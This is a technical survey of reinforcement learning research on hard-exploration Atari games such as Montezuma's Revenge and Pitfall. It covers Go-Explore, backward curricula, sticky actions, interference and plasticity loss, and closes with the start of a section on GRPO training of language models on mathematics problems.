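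Their explanation is that the agent couldn't tell similar rooms apart. In one pair of rooms with the same pool, vine, logs and scorpion, the demonstration goes left in one and right in the other. To choose correctly, the network has to remember how it got there. The backward curriculum makes this hard to learn because an agent that starts in the middle of the game has not seen the earlier rooms. Resets can therefore make a skill harder to learn even when they bring rewards within reach.

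The size of the rewards in Pitfall also caused problems. Treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, while penalties can be as small as one point, and OpenAI's training code capped both at 1. Ecoffet and colleagues found that this made learning nearly impossible even with demonstrations, so they divided all rewards by 1,000 instead.

### More games and a robot arm

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to other games in *First return then explore*, published in *Nature* in 2021. The search adjusted the size of its cells automatically and found routes that beat the average human score in all 55 Atari games they tried, although three needed longer searches. They robustified only eleven, chosen because researchers considered them hard to explore or because earlier agents still scored below people. They write that robustifying the other 44 would have required too many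 resources and that other methods could already play those games well.

The table gives the results without game knowledge. The search played without added randomness, while the trained networks faced sticky actions and random delays.

| Game | Average score of the search | Average score after robustification | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 131,216 | 197,376 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 247 | 260 | 160 |
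| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −4,242 | −3,660 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

In most of these games, the network matched or improved on what the search had found. Part of the improvement comes from training the network on routes from ten searches, which let it follow the best one. Despite this advantage, the network scored below the search in Gravitar and Venture. In Gravitar, one of the two games on which OpenAI's backward curriculum had failed, it reached only 57% of the average search score. The search had already found the rewards there, so the shortfall must come from learning to play well under less predictable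 conditions.

For most games, the demonstrations came from ten searches of 2 billion frames each, and robustification used another 10 billion frames, so search accounted for two thirds of the total. Ecoffet and colleagues set these amounts in advance, so the split doesn't show how many frames each phase needed.

They also returned to Pitfall with game knowledge. Ten searches of 1 billion frames, followed by 15 billion frames of robustification, produced networks that averaged 102,571 points, close to the maximum of 112,000. So the backward curriculum can learn long routes, although it failed to in 2019. This time the network had ten demonstrations, directly imitated the recorded actions for part of its training, and played some episodes from the ordinary start throughout. Any of these changes could have helped.

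A simulated robot arm gives a cleaner comparison, because one search supplied all ten demonstrations. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it earned a reward only for doing so. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO alone found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore's search ran for 20 million frames and found solutions for every shelf. Its cells recorded the gripper's position and whether it was holding the object.

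Robustification then succeeded in 198 of 200 runs, each within 2 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the arm succeeded more than 98.5% of the time over a further 19.7 million frames of training. This final check took almost as many frames as the whole search. They also found that continuing the search after its first success helped, because it found shorter routes that were easier to robustify.

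For comparison, Ecoffet and colleagues trained PPO with a novelty bonus based on the same cells, and it found no reward in 2 billion frames. In all 20 of the runs they examined, the arm had discovered how to grip the object, but in 18 of them it gripped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it. They take this as evidence of derailment, since the arm could not repeat the grip reliably enough to explore further. Some difference is to be expected because the arm always has to touch the object before gripping it. Still, a failure to discover the grip does not explain why these runs found no reward.

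### Returning without resets

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that has to play its way back to a stored cell. The network receives the next cell on the stored route as a goal, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and 3 for reaching the last one. It can skip ahead by up to nine cells. If the network gets stuck, the program makes its actions more random until the network makes progress. The network also learns by imitating its own successful routes.

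Go-Explore without resets, given game knowledge and trained with sticky actions throughout, averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. It can therefore find distant rewards without resets, but its rewards for reaching successive cells make credit assignment easier, much as the checkpoints did for the agent that followed a video. On Pitfall, the version without resets scored about a fifth as much as the version with them, which used 25 billion frames.

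These frames can't be divided into those used for discovery and those used for learning to play, because the agent does both at once. After returning to a cell, it explored with random actions half the time and with its trained network the other half. At first, both methods found new cells at about the same rate. Over all of training, the network found about four times as many as random actions did, because once it had learned to get past one kind of obstacle, it no longer had to rely on chance to get past others of that kind.

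## Testing whether the agent learned a skill or a route

A trained network might have learned little more than a fixed list of button presses, like those Go-Explore's search produces. Its score in an undisturbed game would not show this, so researchers test for skill by disturbing the game.

### High scores from memory

The Atari console had no source of randomness. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the simulator most researchers use, a game always begins in the same state, and the same actions always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested how well a program could do by exploiting this predictability.

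Their program, the Brute, stores each sequence of actions and screens it has been through as a branch of a tree. It follows the best sequence it has found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Because outcomes never vary, it needs to try an action only once at a given point to learn the result. The Brute ignores similarities between screens, so it can't apply what it learned in one situation to another that looks almost the same. Even so, in an earlier comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

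Machado and colleagues then trained the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games, after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
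| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11%. A high score in a deterministic game can therefore come from memory alone.

### What no-ops and sticky actions disturb

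Random no-ops are the milder disturbance. The agent has to do nothing for a random number of steps, usually 0 to 30, before it can play. In most games the hazards run on a timer, so they are in different places when the agent reaches them, and a single memorised list of actions no longer works.

The game is still deterministic after the opening no-ops. With 0 to 30 no-ops there are only 31 versions of the game, and a program could memorise a solution to each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well in this test, and that the no-ops have no effect at all in Freeway.

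Sticky actions disturb play throughout the game. At every frame, the game repeats the last action it carried out, instead of the agent's new one, with a probability that Machado and colleagues set at 0.25. This makes no difference while the agent keeps the joystick in one position. When the agent switches to a jump, the jump starts at least one frame late 25% of the time and at least two frames late 6% of the time. If each decision lasts four frames, about one switch in 256 has no effect before the next decision. A sequence with ten changes of action has a 6% chance of playing out exactly as planned.

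Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones. Machado and colleagues point out that this can interfere badly with an agent on a narrow ledge, where one wrong move is fatal. Sticky actions delay the agent's switch to a new action, so it can compensate by letting go of the joystick before it reaches the edge.

An agent that copes with these disturbances can time its moves and recover from small slips on a familiar route, which is enough for skill acquisition as defined here. Because none of the disturbances changes the rooms, the agent might still fail in a room it has never seen.

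Machado and colleagues recommend using sticky actions in training and testing. They also recommend reporting average scores at fixed points in training instead of the best score, which is biased upwards and hides instability. Few early experiments with demonstrations met this standard. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, DQfD and Ape-X DQfD relied mainly on random no-ops, so their scores on Montezuma's Revenge are weak evidence of skill.

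### OpenAI's agent in a disturbed game

OpenAI tested its agent in three kinds of disturbed game. The shares in the table are approximate because the undisturbed score comes from a single game.

| Condition | Score on Montezuma's Revenge | Share of 74,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 74,500 | 100% |
| 0 to 30 random no-ops | At least 71,500 in most games | 96% or more |
| Sticky actions | About 10,000 on average | 13% |
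| Random actions 1% of the time | 8,400 on average | 11% |

The result with no-ops shows that the network had not simply memorised one list of button presses. OpenAI also sampled the agent's actions from its policy, so even the game that scored 74,500 included a little randomness.

With sticky actions, however, the agent lost most of its score. The remaining 10,000 points are close to what MEME, an unaided agent, averages under the same condition.

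This loss is hard to compare with the Brute's because the two tests differ. Machado and colleagues used sticky actions in both training and testing, while OpenAI added the disturbance only after training, so its agent had no reason to learn to allow for a late jump. Timing errors also matter much more in Montezuma's Revenge than in a game like Space Invaders, because a late jump can be fatal, and an agent whose game ends early misses all the points further along the route. OpenAI reports that people also lose points under such disturbances, though fewer, but it describes this evidence as anecdotal and gives no figures.

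We can estimate how many random actions the agent withstood from its scoring rate in the undisturbed game, which was roughly 100 points a second. At that rate, 8,400 points take about 80 seconds, or 1,200 decisions at four frames each. With 1% of actions random, the agent would have got through about a dozen of them before its game ended. This estimate is rough because points do not come evenly and the agent has several lives, but a memorised sequence would probably have gone wrong after one or two random actions.

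So the agent had learned to recover from some mistakes, but after 50 billion frames it still couldn't do so reliably enough to play for long in a slightly disturbed game. This weakens OpenAI's argument that learning was the easier problem, because the agent had learned to play only by the standard of one undisturbed game.

### Training with the disturbance

The low scores don't show whether the agent would have learned to cope with sticky actions if it had practised with them. Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone tested this in 2015 with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks instead of training them step by step. Machado and colleagues report that one version evolved in deterministic games and the other in games with some randomness. The second version scored lower in undisturbed games but was more robust to several kinds of disturbance.

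Go-Explore provides the closest comparison for Montezuma's Revenge, because its networks trained with random no-ops and sticky actions. The networks trained without game knowledge averaged 43,763 points with both and almost always solved level 1. Ecoffet and colleagues tested each network in at least 155 games, five for each possible number of no-ops. They chose the best of several saved versions of each network, then tested it again so that a lucky first result would not inflate the score.

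With sticky actions, these networks scored more than four times as much as OpenAI's agent. Training with added randomness probably explains much of the difference, but Ecoffet and colleagues also used ten demonstrations instead of one. Training on the same ten demonstrations without the randomness would show how much each change contributed. Mhammedi and Cohan's agent, which also trained with a backward curriculum, scored even higher with sticky actions. A backward curriculum can therefore produce reliable play, even though OpenAI's single run with it did not.

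### Beyond the trained levels

The networks that trained on routes found with game knowledge went much further. Their demonstrations ended after level 3, but on average the networks solved 49.7 levels and scored 666,474 points. The best game lasted 28.7 hours at normal speed and reached 18 million points after 1,441 levels.

Every level after the third is nearly identical to it, so these numbers are weaker evidence of a very general skill than they seem. The score on the screen and the timing of hazards such as the laser beams change between levels. A network that has learned level 3 can repeat it until it makes too many mistakes or runs out of time, and many games ended only because they reached the limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours.

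An average of nearly 50 levels is still good evidence of reliability. It means the networks lost all their lives less than once in 50 levels on average, even with sticky actions and unfamiliar timing. A memorised sequence of actions could not survive that long under those conditions. But the networks did not have to find their way through new rooms, so the result doesn't show that they could.

The networks trained without game knowledge provide a small test of this. Ecoffet and colleagues single out one of the five that also solved level 2 every time. Only one of the 100 searches had solved level 2, so this network had probably trained on that search's route. If so, near-perfect play in level 1 did not enable the other four to complete a level they had not been shown.

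The repeated levels also make scores a poor measure of relative skill. OpenAI's demonstration earned 71,500 points but did not complete level 3, while the demonstrations that led to an average score of 666,474 earned 35,200 to 51,900. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute much of their advantage to demonstrations that reached the end of that level. Of two agents equally good at timing jumps, one could score ten times as much as the other just because its demonstrations covered the part of the game that repeats.

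### The dispute over resets in training

Alex Irpan objected to Go-Explore's claims in a blog post the day Uber announced the method in 2018. Part of his complaint was that Go-Explore had been tested only with random no-ops, while the best earlier agent had faced sticky actions. He thought retraining the networks would easily fix this, and Ecoffet and colleagues retrained them for their paper.

Irpan was more concerned that training relied on a deterministic game and resets to saved states. He wrote that such resets place "a large asterisk" on comparisons with agents that never had them. He argued that researchers use Atari games to develop methods for other problems, many of which don't allow resets or exact repetition. He wanted to see an agent succeed with sticky actions throughout training and no control over where it started.

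Ecoffet and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of problem. In the first, the agent has to cope with randomness only after training. For example, a robot that searches for disaster survivors will face an unpredictable world, but its designers can train it in a simulator first. Ecoffet and colleagues see no reason in principle to avoid a deterministic simulator if it helps find a solution, provided the finished robot is reliable. The second kind requires randomness in training as well, for example when no good simulator exists. They limit their claims to the first kind and suggest separate benchmarks for each.

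Their reply is convincing on the narrower question of whether the finished agent has skill. The trained network starts at the beginning of the game, gets only the screen as input and plays with sticky actions. The way it learned doesn't make that performance less reliable. Irpan's objection matters more for judging how hard discovery was, because restoring saved states makes the search much easier.

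Deterministic training could affect which skill an agent learns. Irpan imagines an archery game with a tiny target worth 100 points and a larger one worth 50. In still air, a search will choose the tiny target. Suppose that in strong wind even a perfect archer hits it only 10% of the time but hits the larger one 80% of the time. The tiny target is then worth an average of 10 points a shot and the larger one 40, so a network trained to reproduce the search's solution would practise the wrong shot for strong wind.

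Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own example, in which a search finds a way to run across a busy highway and ignores a safe bridge. They suggest training on more demonstrations, so that if some of them use the bridge, the network can fall back on it. The problem was evidently not serious in level 1 of Montezuma's Revenge, which the networks solved almost every time. It could partly explain why the network scored below the search in Gravitar, though Gravitar may simply be hard to learn.

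Later experiments support Irpan's view that randomness throughout training creates a different problem. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, an agent that seeks situations it can't yet predict. The agent stopped finding new rooms almost immediately when it trained on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game reward. Adding the game reward helped only slightly. A modified agent, BYOL-Hindsight, explored most of the rooms under the same conditions and did as well as the original did without sticky actions. There were only three runs of each, but the difference was large.

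A likely explanation is that random delays are unpredictable, so the original agent could keep earning its bonus without going anywhere new. Sticky actions in training can therefore make discovery harder, in addition to requiring more skill.

The version of Go-Explore that plays its way back to stored cells met both of Irpan's conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues report that, with game knowledge, their later version with resets averaged 1,731,645 points and the version without resets averaged 97,728. The difference probably exaggerates how much resets improve the agent's skill, because once an agent can reliably complete level 3, its score depends more on the time limit than on the game's difficulty.

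### Practice from more starting states

Sticky actions teach an agent to recover partly by pushing it into states it would not otherwise visit. Starting episodes from a wider range of states can have a similar effect. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) uses this method with simulated robots that learn to walk, hop and swim.

In the standard versions of these tasks, the robot always starts in nearly the same position. A walker that starts upright learns to walk well, but a small push makes it fall over, and it can't get up. The walker has learned a route without much of the skill it seems to show. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such behaviour "trajectory-centric", meaning that it works only near the path the robot usually followed in training.

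They designed new versions in which the walker sometimes starts lying on the ground and the swimmer starts facing in a random direction. They also changed the rewards, made the robots weaker or heavier, and no longer ended an episode when the robot fell. They then tested the trained robots with disturbances that were absent from training, pushing the walker and hopper for half a second and turning the swimmer, and measured how far each one travelled.

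The robots trained from varied starts were the most robust. For the walker and hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared them with robots trained from a narrow range of starts, and episodes in both groups continued after a fall. The extra training time after a fall therefore does not by itself explain the improvement.

Irpan cites this work to show how much starting states matter, and he is right that they can change the result more than the choice of network does. A wider range of starts required the robot to learn more in these tasks, whereas resets near a reward make Montezuma's Revenge easier. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found that a broader range of starts made the behaviour of simulated robots more robust, but slowed learning and lowered the final reward. A reset can therefore reduce the need for discovery or increase the skill the agent has to learn, depending on where it puts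 the agent.

In *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024) used resets for both purposes in turn. Their simulated robots earn a reward only for completing a task, such as stacking cubes or inserting a peg into a hole. In the first stage, a separate backward curriculum for each demonstration teaches the robot to succeed from that demonstration's starting position.

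At this point the robot almost always succeeds from the demonstrated starting positions. With very few demonstrations, though, it usually fails from most other starting positions. Testing only from the demonstrated positions would make the robot look far more skilled than it is.

The second stage uses a forward curriculum to extend that ability. It draws 1,000 ordinary starting positions, adds the demonstrated ones and records the last five attempts from each. The robot practises most often from positions where it succeeds sometimes, but less than 75% of the time. It practises less often from positions where it always fails, and least often from those it has already mastered. At first, many of the most useful positions are close to the demonstrated ones, and the range widens as the robot improves.

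Tao and colleagues compared this method with a version that followed the same backward curriculum but then practised from randomly chosen ordinary starting positions. The forward curriculum helped most when demonstrations were few. It improved success at picking up a cube when the agent had one demonstration, at stacking cubes when it had five or fewer, and at inserting a peg when it had ten or fewer. In the peg task, the size of the peg and the positions of the peg, hole and robot vary. In a larger test with five demonstrations per run, 29 of 30 runs passed 80% success within 6 million steps.

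These robots received exact measurements of their surroundings, so, unlike an Atari agent, they did not have to learn to interpret a screen. The experiment still separates learning a route to the reward from learning to reach it from most starting positions. The robot learned the first through the backward curriculum, but needed further practice to learn the second. Montezuma's Revenge always has the same opening, so an agent can score highly there without that further practice.

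## When the reward has been found and the agent still does not learn

Resets and demonstrations test OpenAI's claim by leading the agent to rewards it had not found. Researchers can also test whether an agent learns from a reward already in its training data, as it should if finding the reward were the only difficulty. DQfD's low score gives some reason to doubt the claim, since its memory held the player's rewards throughout training. Later experiments looked more closely at agents that had stopped improving.

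### The Memento experiment

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) began with a version of Rainbow (a value-based agent that combines several improvements to DQN) that had a count-based novelty bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent quickly reached 6,600 points, then made no further progress in a run of 200 million frames.

They then trained a second agent of the same design, starting every episode from the position where the original had stopped. They called it the Memento agent, after the film about a man who can't remember how he got where he is. It soon passed 6,600 points, and its highest score over repeated restarts was 14,500.

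That score presumably includes the 6,600 points scored before the Memento agent started, so the agent itself would have added about 7,900. The score is also a maximum, not an average, and no single network earned it by playing from the start of the game.

Fedus and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the Memento agent's progress. The agent soon passed the plateau whether it started with a copy of the original agent's weights or with random weights, so it did not need skills from the earlier rooms. They also trained the original agent for longer and, separately, doubled the size of its network. They tried both changes with learning targets that summed 1, 3 or 10 steps of reward, using five random seeds. None of these agents reliably beat the original's best score.

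The Memento agent also made further progress in Gravitar and Venture. The main text lists Private Eye as another success, but the appendix reports a slightly lower score for that game. Fedus and colleagues attribute the lower score to the game's countdown timer, which leaves less time for an agent that starts late.

For the full set of Atari games, they used Rainbow without the novelty bonus and chose the starting state automatically. They took one playthrough from the agent's replay buffer, its store of recent steps, and started the Memento agent at the point where the score first reached its maximum. The Memento agent improved on the original agent in 75% of games, and most of its failures came from starting in a position with no way out. The table compares the Memento agent with other changes to Rainbow.

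| Change to Rainbow | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Memento agent, one starting state | +25.0% |
| Memento agent, several starting states | +11.9% |
| 400 million frames of training instead of 200 million | +3.3% |
| Network of twice the capacity | +7.4% |

A caption in the appendix reports no median improvement for the larger network, but either figure is well below 25%. The same experiment with plain DQN produced a median gain of 17%.

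### How one room can damage another

Fedus and colleagues explain these results by interference, in which learning one part of a game damages what the network has learned about another. An agent normally uses the same weights to estimate the value of actions in every room. Suppose that in the first room it values jumping over the skull at 5.0 and waiting at 4.9. It then reaches a new room, where a jump kills it, and training lowers its estimate for jumping there. If the same update also lowers its estimate for jumping in the first room to 4.8, the agent will wait in that room, and it will not reach the new one again until it relearns to jump.

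The Memento agent can't cause this damage, because its updates don't change the original network.

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect with a small example. An agent trained in one 20 by 20 room, where it had to head for the bottom-right corner, and then in another room, where it had to head for the top-left. As DQN learned the second room, its performance in the first collapsed, even though its input always included the room number. A simpler learner that represented the two rooms with separate features kept its skill in the first.

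Fedus and colleagues looked for interference in Atari games by dividing each game into segments at points where the score changed. They trained Rainbow on steps from one segment, with the learning targets held fixed, and measured how its prediction error changed in the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the error in all segments. In Montezuma's Revenge, they tested the first five segments, which include taking the first key and leaving the first room. Training on any of the five increased the error in all the others.

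Q\*bert behaved mostly like Pong, although training on later segments worsened predictions about the opening. In Breakout, training on later segments worsened predictions about earlier ones more than the reverse. The Memento agent had made little progress in Pong and Q\*bert and much more in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout, as the interference explanation predicts. But the comparison covers only four games, which Fedus and colleagues chose with the Memento results in mind.

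Training on one segment at a time is also harsher than ordinary training, in which the replay buffer mixes steps from different parts of the game, though often poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge, Rainbow trained almost entirely on the opening at first, then on several segments together, and later mainly on the latest segment it had reached. Once it had reached all five segments, its training shifted back and forth among them.

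A larger prediction error can make the agent play worse only if it changes which action looks best. Liu and colleagues point out that a damaging update may take several steps to affect the agent's behaviour, if it does at all.

### What lay beyond the plateau

Fedus and colleagues conclude that exploration did not hold the original agent back in Montezuma's Revenge, since its replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau. They argue that the agent could not learn from this experience without getting worse at the play that had brought it there.

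But an agent can experience a place without finding its rewards. The original agent never scored much above 6,600, so the steps beyond the plateau presumably contained few if any of the game's later rewards. In the wider Atari test, the starting state was the point where a recorded game reached its highest score, so the rest of that game had no net gain to learn from. The Memento agent therefore still had to discover the next reward, so the experiment is not quite the reverse test it appears to be.

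Restarting made this discovery easier. Suppose the original agent reached the plateau in half its episodes and spent a tenth of each of those episodes beyond it. If all episodes were equally long, only 5% of its experience would come from the frontier, the edge of what it had explored. The Memento agent gets all of its experience there, so it would search the frontier 20 times as much in the same number of frames. It also avoids derailment on the way to the frontier, because it starts there.

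The wider Atari results give some idea of how much this could matter. The Memento agent needed 5 million frames to match the median gain that Rainbow made in an extra 200 million, a factor of 40. If Rainbow spent 2.5% of its time past the Memento agent's starting point, the extra search would be enough to explain that factor. Such a low share is plausible in many games, since the starting point is the high point of a recorded game.

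Extra search is a less complete explanation in Montezuma's Revenge, where much longer training produced no reliable progress. But the original agent's novelty bonus would have faded as it kept visiting the same rooms. If the Memento agent started with fresh visit counts, it would have earned a larger bonus in those rooms.

When Fedus and colleagues used several starting states instead of one, the median gain fell by half, although a larger share of games improved. Part of the 25% gain therefore seems to come from practising the same situation repeatedly.

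### One late start, two explanations

OpenAI started its agent late in the game and concluded that exploration had been the main obstacle. Fedus and colleagues also started an agent late in the game but concluded that the obstacle was interference. A late start reduces both problems, so we can't tell from a higher score alone which one mattered.

The two experiments did differ in other ways:

| | OpenAI's backward curriculum | Memento agent |
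|---|---|---|
| Starting states | From a person's recorded game, moving back to the opening | The position where another agent stopped |
| Known reward ahead | Yes, in the recording | No |
| Network | One for the whole game | A separate one for the later part |
| Has to learn the early game | Yes | No |
| Researchers' explanation | The agent bypassed most of the exploration | The agent avoided interference |

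OpenAI's single network eventually played from the opening, so interference can't have been insurmountable, although the network had to be much larger than usual. But the Memento agent had no recording of the route ahead, so its success can't have come from being shown where the next reward was.

Go-Explore's search also restarts from places it has already reached, and it progresses rapidly without a neural network that could suffer from interference. Fedus and colleagues note the close connection to their experiment. A late start can clearly help discovery by itself, so they would need to show that avoiding interference has a further benefit.

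One test would start each episode at the beginning of the game and let the original network, with its weights frozen, play as far as the plateau, where a new network would take over. This would prevent interference without giving the agent extra time at the frontier. A second test would start a single network at the plateau while it continued to train on stored steps from earlier rooms. That agent would have the extra search time but would still be exposed to interference. If the new network made progress and the single one did not, that would favour the explanation of Fedus and colleagues. The opposite result would favour OpenAI's.

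### How rare rewards and interference can combine

Both explanations may be right. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that gets stuck because of interference and scarce rewards together. Its main example is a game with two situations and two actions, in which a different action earns a reward in each situation.

The policy has separate weights for each situation, plus a shared weight that favours one action in both. Learning to choose action 1 in situation 1 therefore also makes it more likely in situation 2, where it is wrong. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation. With a basic policy-gradient method, J₁ changes at the rate

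2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂)

The rate for J₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. The squared term is what the agent learns from the situation itself, and the term after the minus sign is interference from the other situation.

If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.1025 while J₂ falls at 0.0063. The agent gets better in the situation it already handles fairly well and worse in the other. If it later reaches 0.99 in situation 1 and has dropped to 0.01 in situation 2, its total score rises about 640 times more slowly than it would with both probabilities at 0.5, which would look like a plateau on a learning curve.

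The plateau requires both causes. It disappears if each situation has its own network. It also disappears, even with the shared weight, if the agent learns from uniformly random actions or a teacher supplies the correct ones, because the agent then keeps getting useful examples of the action it would otherwise rarely choose. With eight situations instead of two, learning typically passed through several plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

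If the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge affect each other in this way, OpenAI and Fedus et al. may each have removed a real cause of failure. An agent that plays a room badly rarely finds the reward there, and learning other rooms can make it play that room even worse. Starting the agent later in the game reduces both effects.

Schaul and colleagues only conjecture that this happens in Montezuma's Revenge. Their analysis also assumes that the agent learns from its current behaviour, whereas Rainbow also learns from older steps, which should weaken the effect. They suggest a larger or differently structured network as one test for interference. Doubling the network's size in the Memento experiment did not help, which counts somewhat against the interference explanation. But a wider network still shares its weights between rooms, so interference could remain.

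### Forgetting rooms the agent could already play

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested forgetting in Montezuma's Revenge without starting some agents further into the game than others. They first trained an agent on a version of the game that began in Room 7, then on the whole game from the first room. The agent used PPO with the novelty bonus of random network distillation.

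While the agent learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. It began to enter Room 7 again after about 20 million steps, and its success rate there then improved but never returned to its earlier level. The agent had already learned to play this room, so its later poor results there were not caused by a failure to find the reward.

For comparison, Wołczyk and colleagues trained two other versions with measures to prevent forgetting. One used behaviour cloning. It stored screens from the later rooms with the action probabilities of the pre-trained agent, and an extra loss penalised the network for moving away from them. The other used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights according to their importance for the earlier skill. The penalty is

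Σ Fᵢ(θ\*ᵢ − θᵢ)²

where θ\*ᵢ is a weight after the first stage of training, θᵢ is its current value and Fᵢ measures its importance.

Both versions stayed close to their original success rate in Room 7. The one with behaviour cloning also learned the whole game faster and scored higher than the agent with no protection. Its advantage appeared at around 20 million steps, when the agents began to reach Room 7. Elastic weight consolidation sped up learning too, but the agent levelled off at a lower score.

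All three agents played the same game from the same starting point and differed only in their measures against forgetting. This makes the experiment better evidence of interference in Montezuma's Revenge than the Memento result, though it concerns the loss of a skill rather than a plateau. Agents that kept their old skills also went on to visit more rooms, so forgetting affected discovery too.

OpenAI's curriculum gives the network much less opportunity to forget, because every successful attempt continues into later parts of the game. The agent in Wołczyk and colleagues moved directly from Room 7 to the opening and did not see the later rooms again for millions of steps.

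A larger network may not solve this problem. Wołczyk and colleagues also took a simulated robot that had learned the last two of four tasks and trained it on all four in order. It forgot the two tasks it had learned, whatever the size of its network. With behaviour cloning, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time, while ordinary further training did no better than starting from scratch. The doubled network's failure in the Memento experiment is therefore weaker evidence against interference.

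### Fresh weights without a late start

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call plasticity loss. This differs from interference, which damages what a network has already learned, but either can stop an agent's score from rising.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to test for loss of plasticity without changing where the agent starts. Partway through training, they froze the last layers of a DQN agent's network, added new layers to learn corrections, and subtracted the output of a frozen copy of the new layers. At first the new layers and their copy cancel exactly, so the agent's predictions and behaviour don't change, but it can learn with fresh weights.

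The new layers doubled the agent's final score in Phoenix, where its score had stopped rising, but made no difference in Assault. Nikishin and colleagues attribute the Assault plateau to exploration, because they found that the game changes at about 2,800 points and requires an action the agent had not needed before. The two learning curves were similarly flat, so one can't tell from the shape of a curve which problem an agent has.

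Plasticity loss is unlikely to be the main reason for the plateau in Montezuma's Revenge, because the Memento agent that started with the original agent's weights also made quick progress. Plasticity loss may still slow learning, however. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained agents with random network distillation on the game and ran each version 20 times. Agents scored higher when training kept their weights closer to their initial values or range.

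One of their methods shrinks every weight by one part in 100 million after each update and adds an equally small random amount. A million updates would shrink a weight by only about 1%, so it is not obvious why this helps. Juliani and Ash also suggest that the game's subtasks may interfere with each other, and they leave how to separate this from plasticity loss to future work.

### Learning from another agent's play

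In the Memento experiment, the data probably lacked the next reward. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided that problem by training two agents on the same data. An active agent played the game, while a passive agent learned only from the active agent's steps. The two agents had the same kind of network and trained on identical batches in the same order, with only their random initial weights differing.

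The active agent learned from these data, so the data contained the rewards it needed. Yet Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent generally did much worse across 57 Atari games.

They then removed the difference in initial weights by copying a trained agent. They froze the original and let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting steps. The copy started with the same skill as the original, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

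The main difficulty was estimating the value of actions that the active agent rarely took. The two agents usually gave similar values to the actions the active agent took, but on average their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states. An active agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but a passive agent may have no data on that action, as in the three-state example from Song and colleagues.

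Ostrovski and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Giving the passive agent the active agent's learning targets closed only a small part of it, so errors in the passive agent's own targets were not the main cause. More updates on the same data made the passive agent perform worse, which rules out too little training. When it trained only its last layer and shared the rest with the active agent, the two performed about equally well. This suggests that the passive network generalised poorly from actions in the data to actions that were rare or missing.

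The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the agent's training data came from its own games, and it disappeared when half did. This may be one reason Ape-X DQfD, which trained mostly on its own play, learned so well from recorded games.

This failure differs from interference, which can damage estimates that were already correct. The passive agent lacked the data it needed to correct its estimates. The four games that Ostrovski and colleagues studied in most detail, which include Pong and Breakout, are not hard-exploration games, so their results can't show how much of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge comes from discovery. The results do show that an agent may need to explore even when its data already contain the reward, because it has to learn which of its other choices are wrong.

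## The same test on language models: starting from part of a solution

Researchers now use similar help to train language models on mathematics problems. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program then checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and usually 0 otherwise. On a problem it almost never solves, the model rarely receives a reward, much like an early Atari agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

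### Groups in which every attempt fails

The usual training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which is based on PPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the simplest version, answer i has the advantage

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

where r_i is its reward and G is the number of answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

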